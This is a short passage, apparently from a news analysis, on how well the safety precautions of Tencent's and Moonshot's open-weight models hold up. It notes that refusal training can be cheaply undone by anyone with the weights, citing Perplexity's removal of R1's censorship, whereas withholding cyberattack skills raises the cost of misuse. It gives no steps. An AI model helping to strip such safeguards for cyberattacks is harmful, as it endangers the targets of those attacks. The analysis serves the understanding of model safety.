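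How well the newer precautions work depends on how the developers implemented them. If Tencent and Moonshot only taught their models to refuse requests for cyberattacks, anyone with the weights could probably undo that training cheaply, as Perplexity did with R1's censorship. If they instead kept the models from learning how to carry out cyberattacks, an attacker would have to teach the models those skills, which takes suitable data, more computing power and some expertise.
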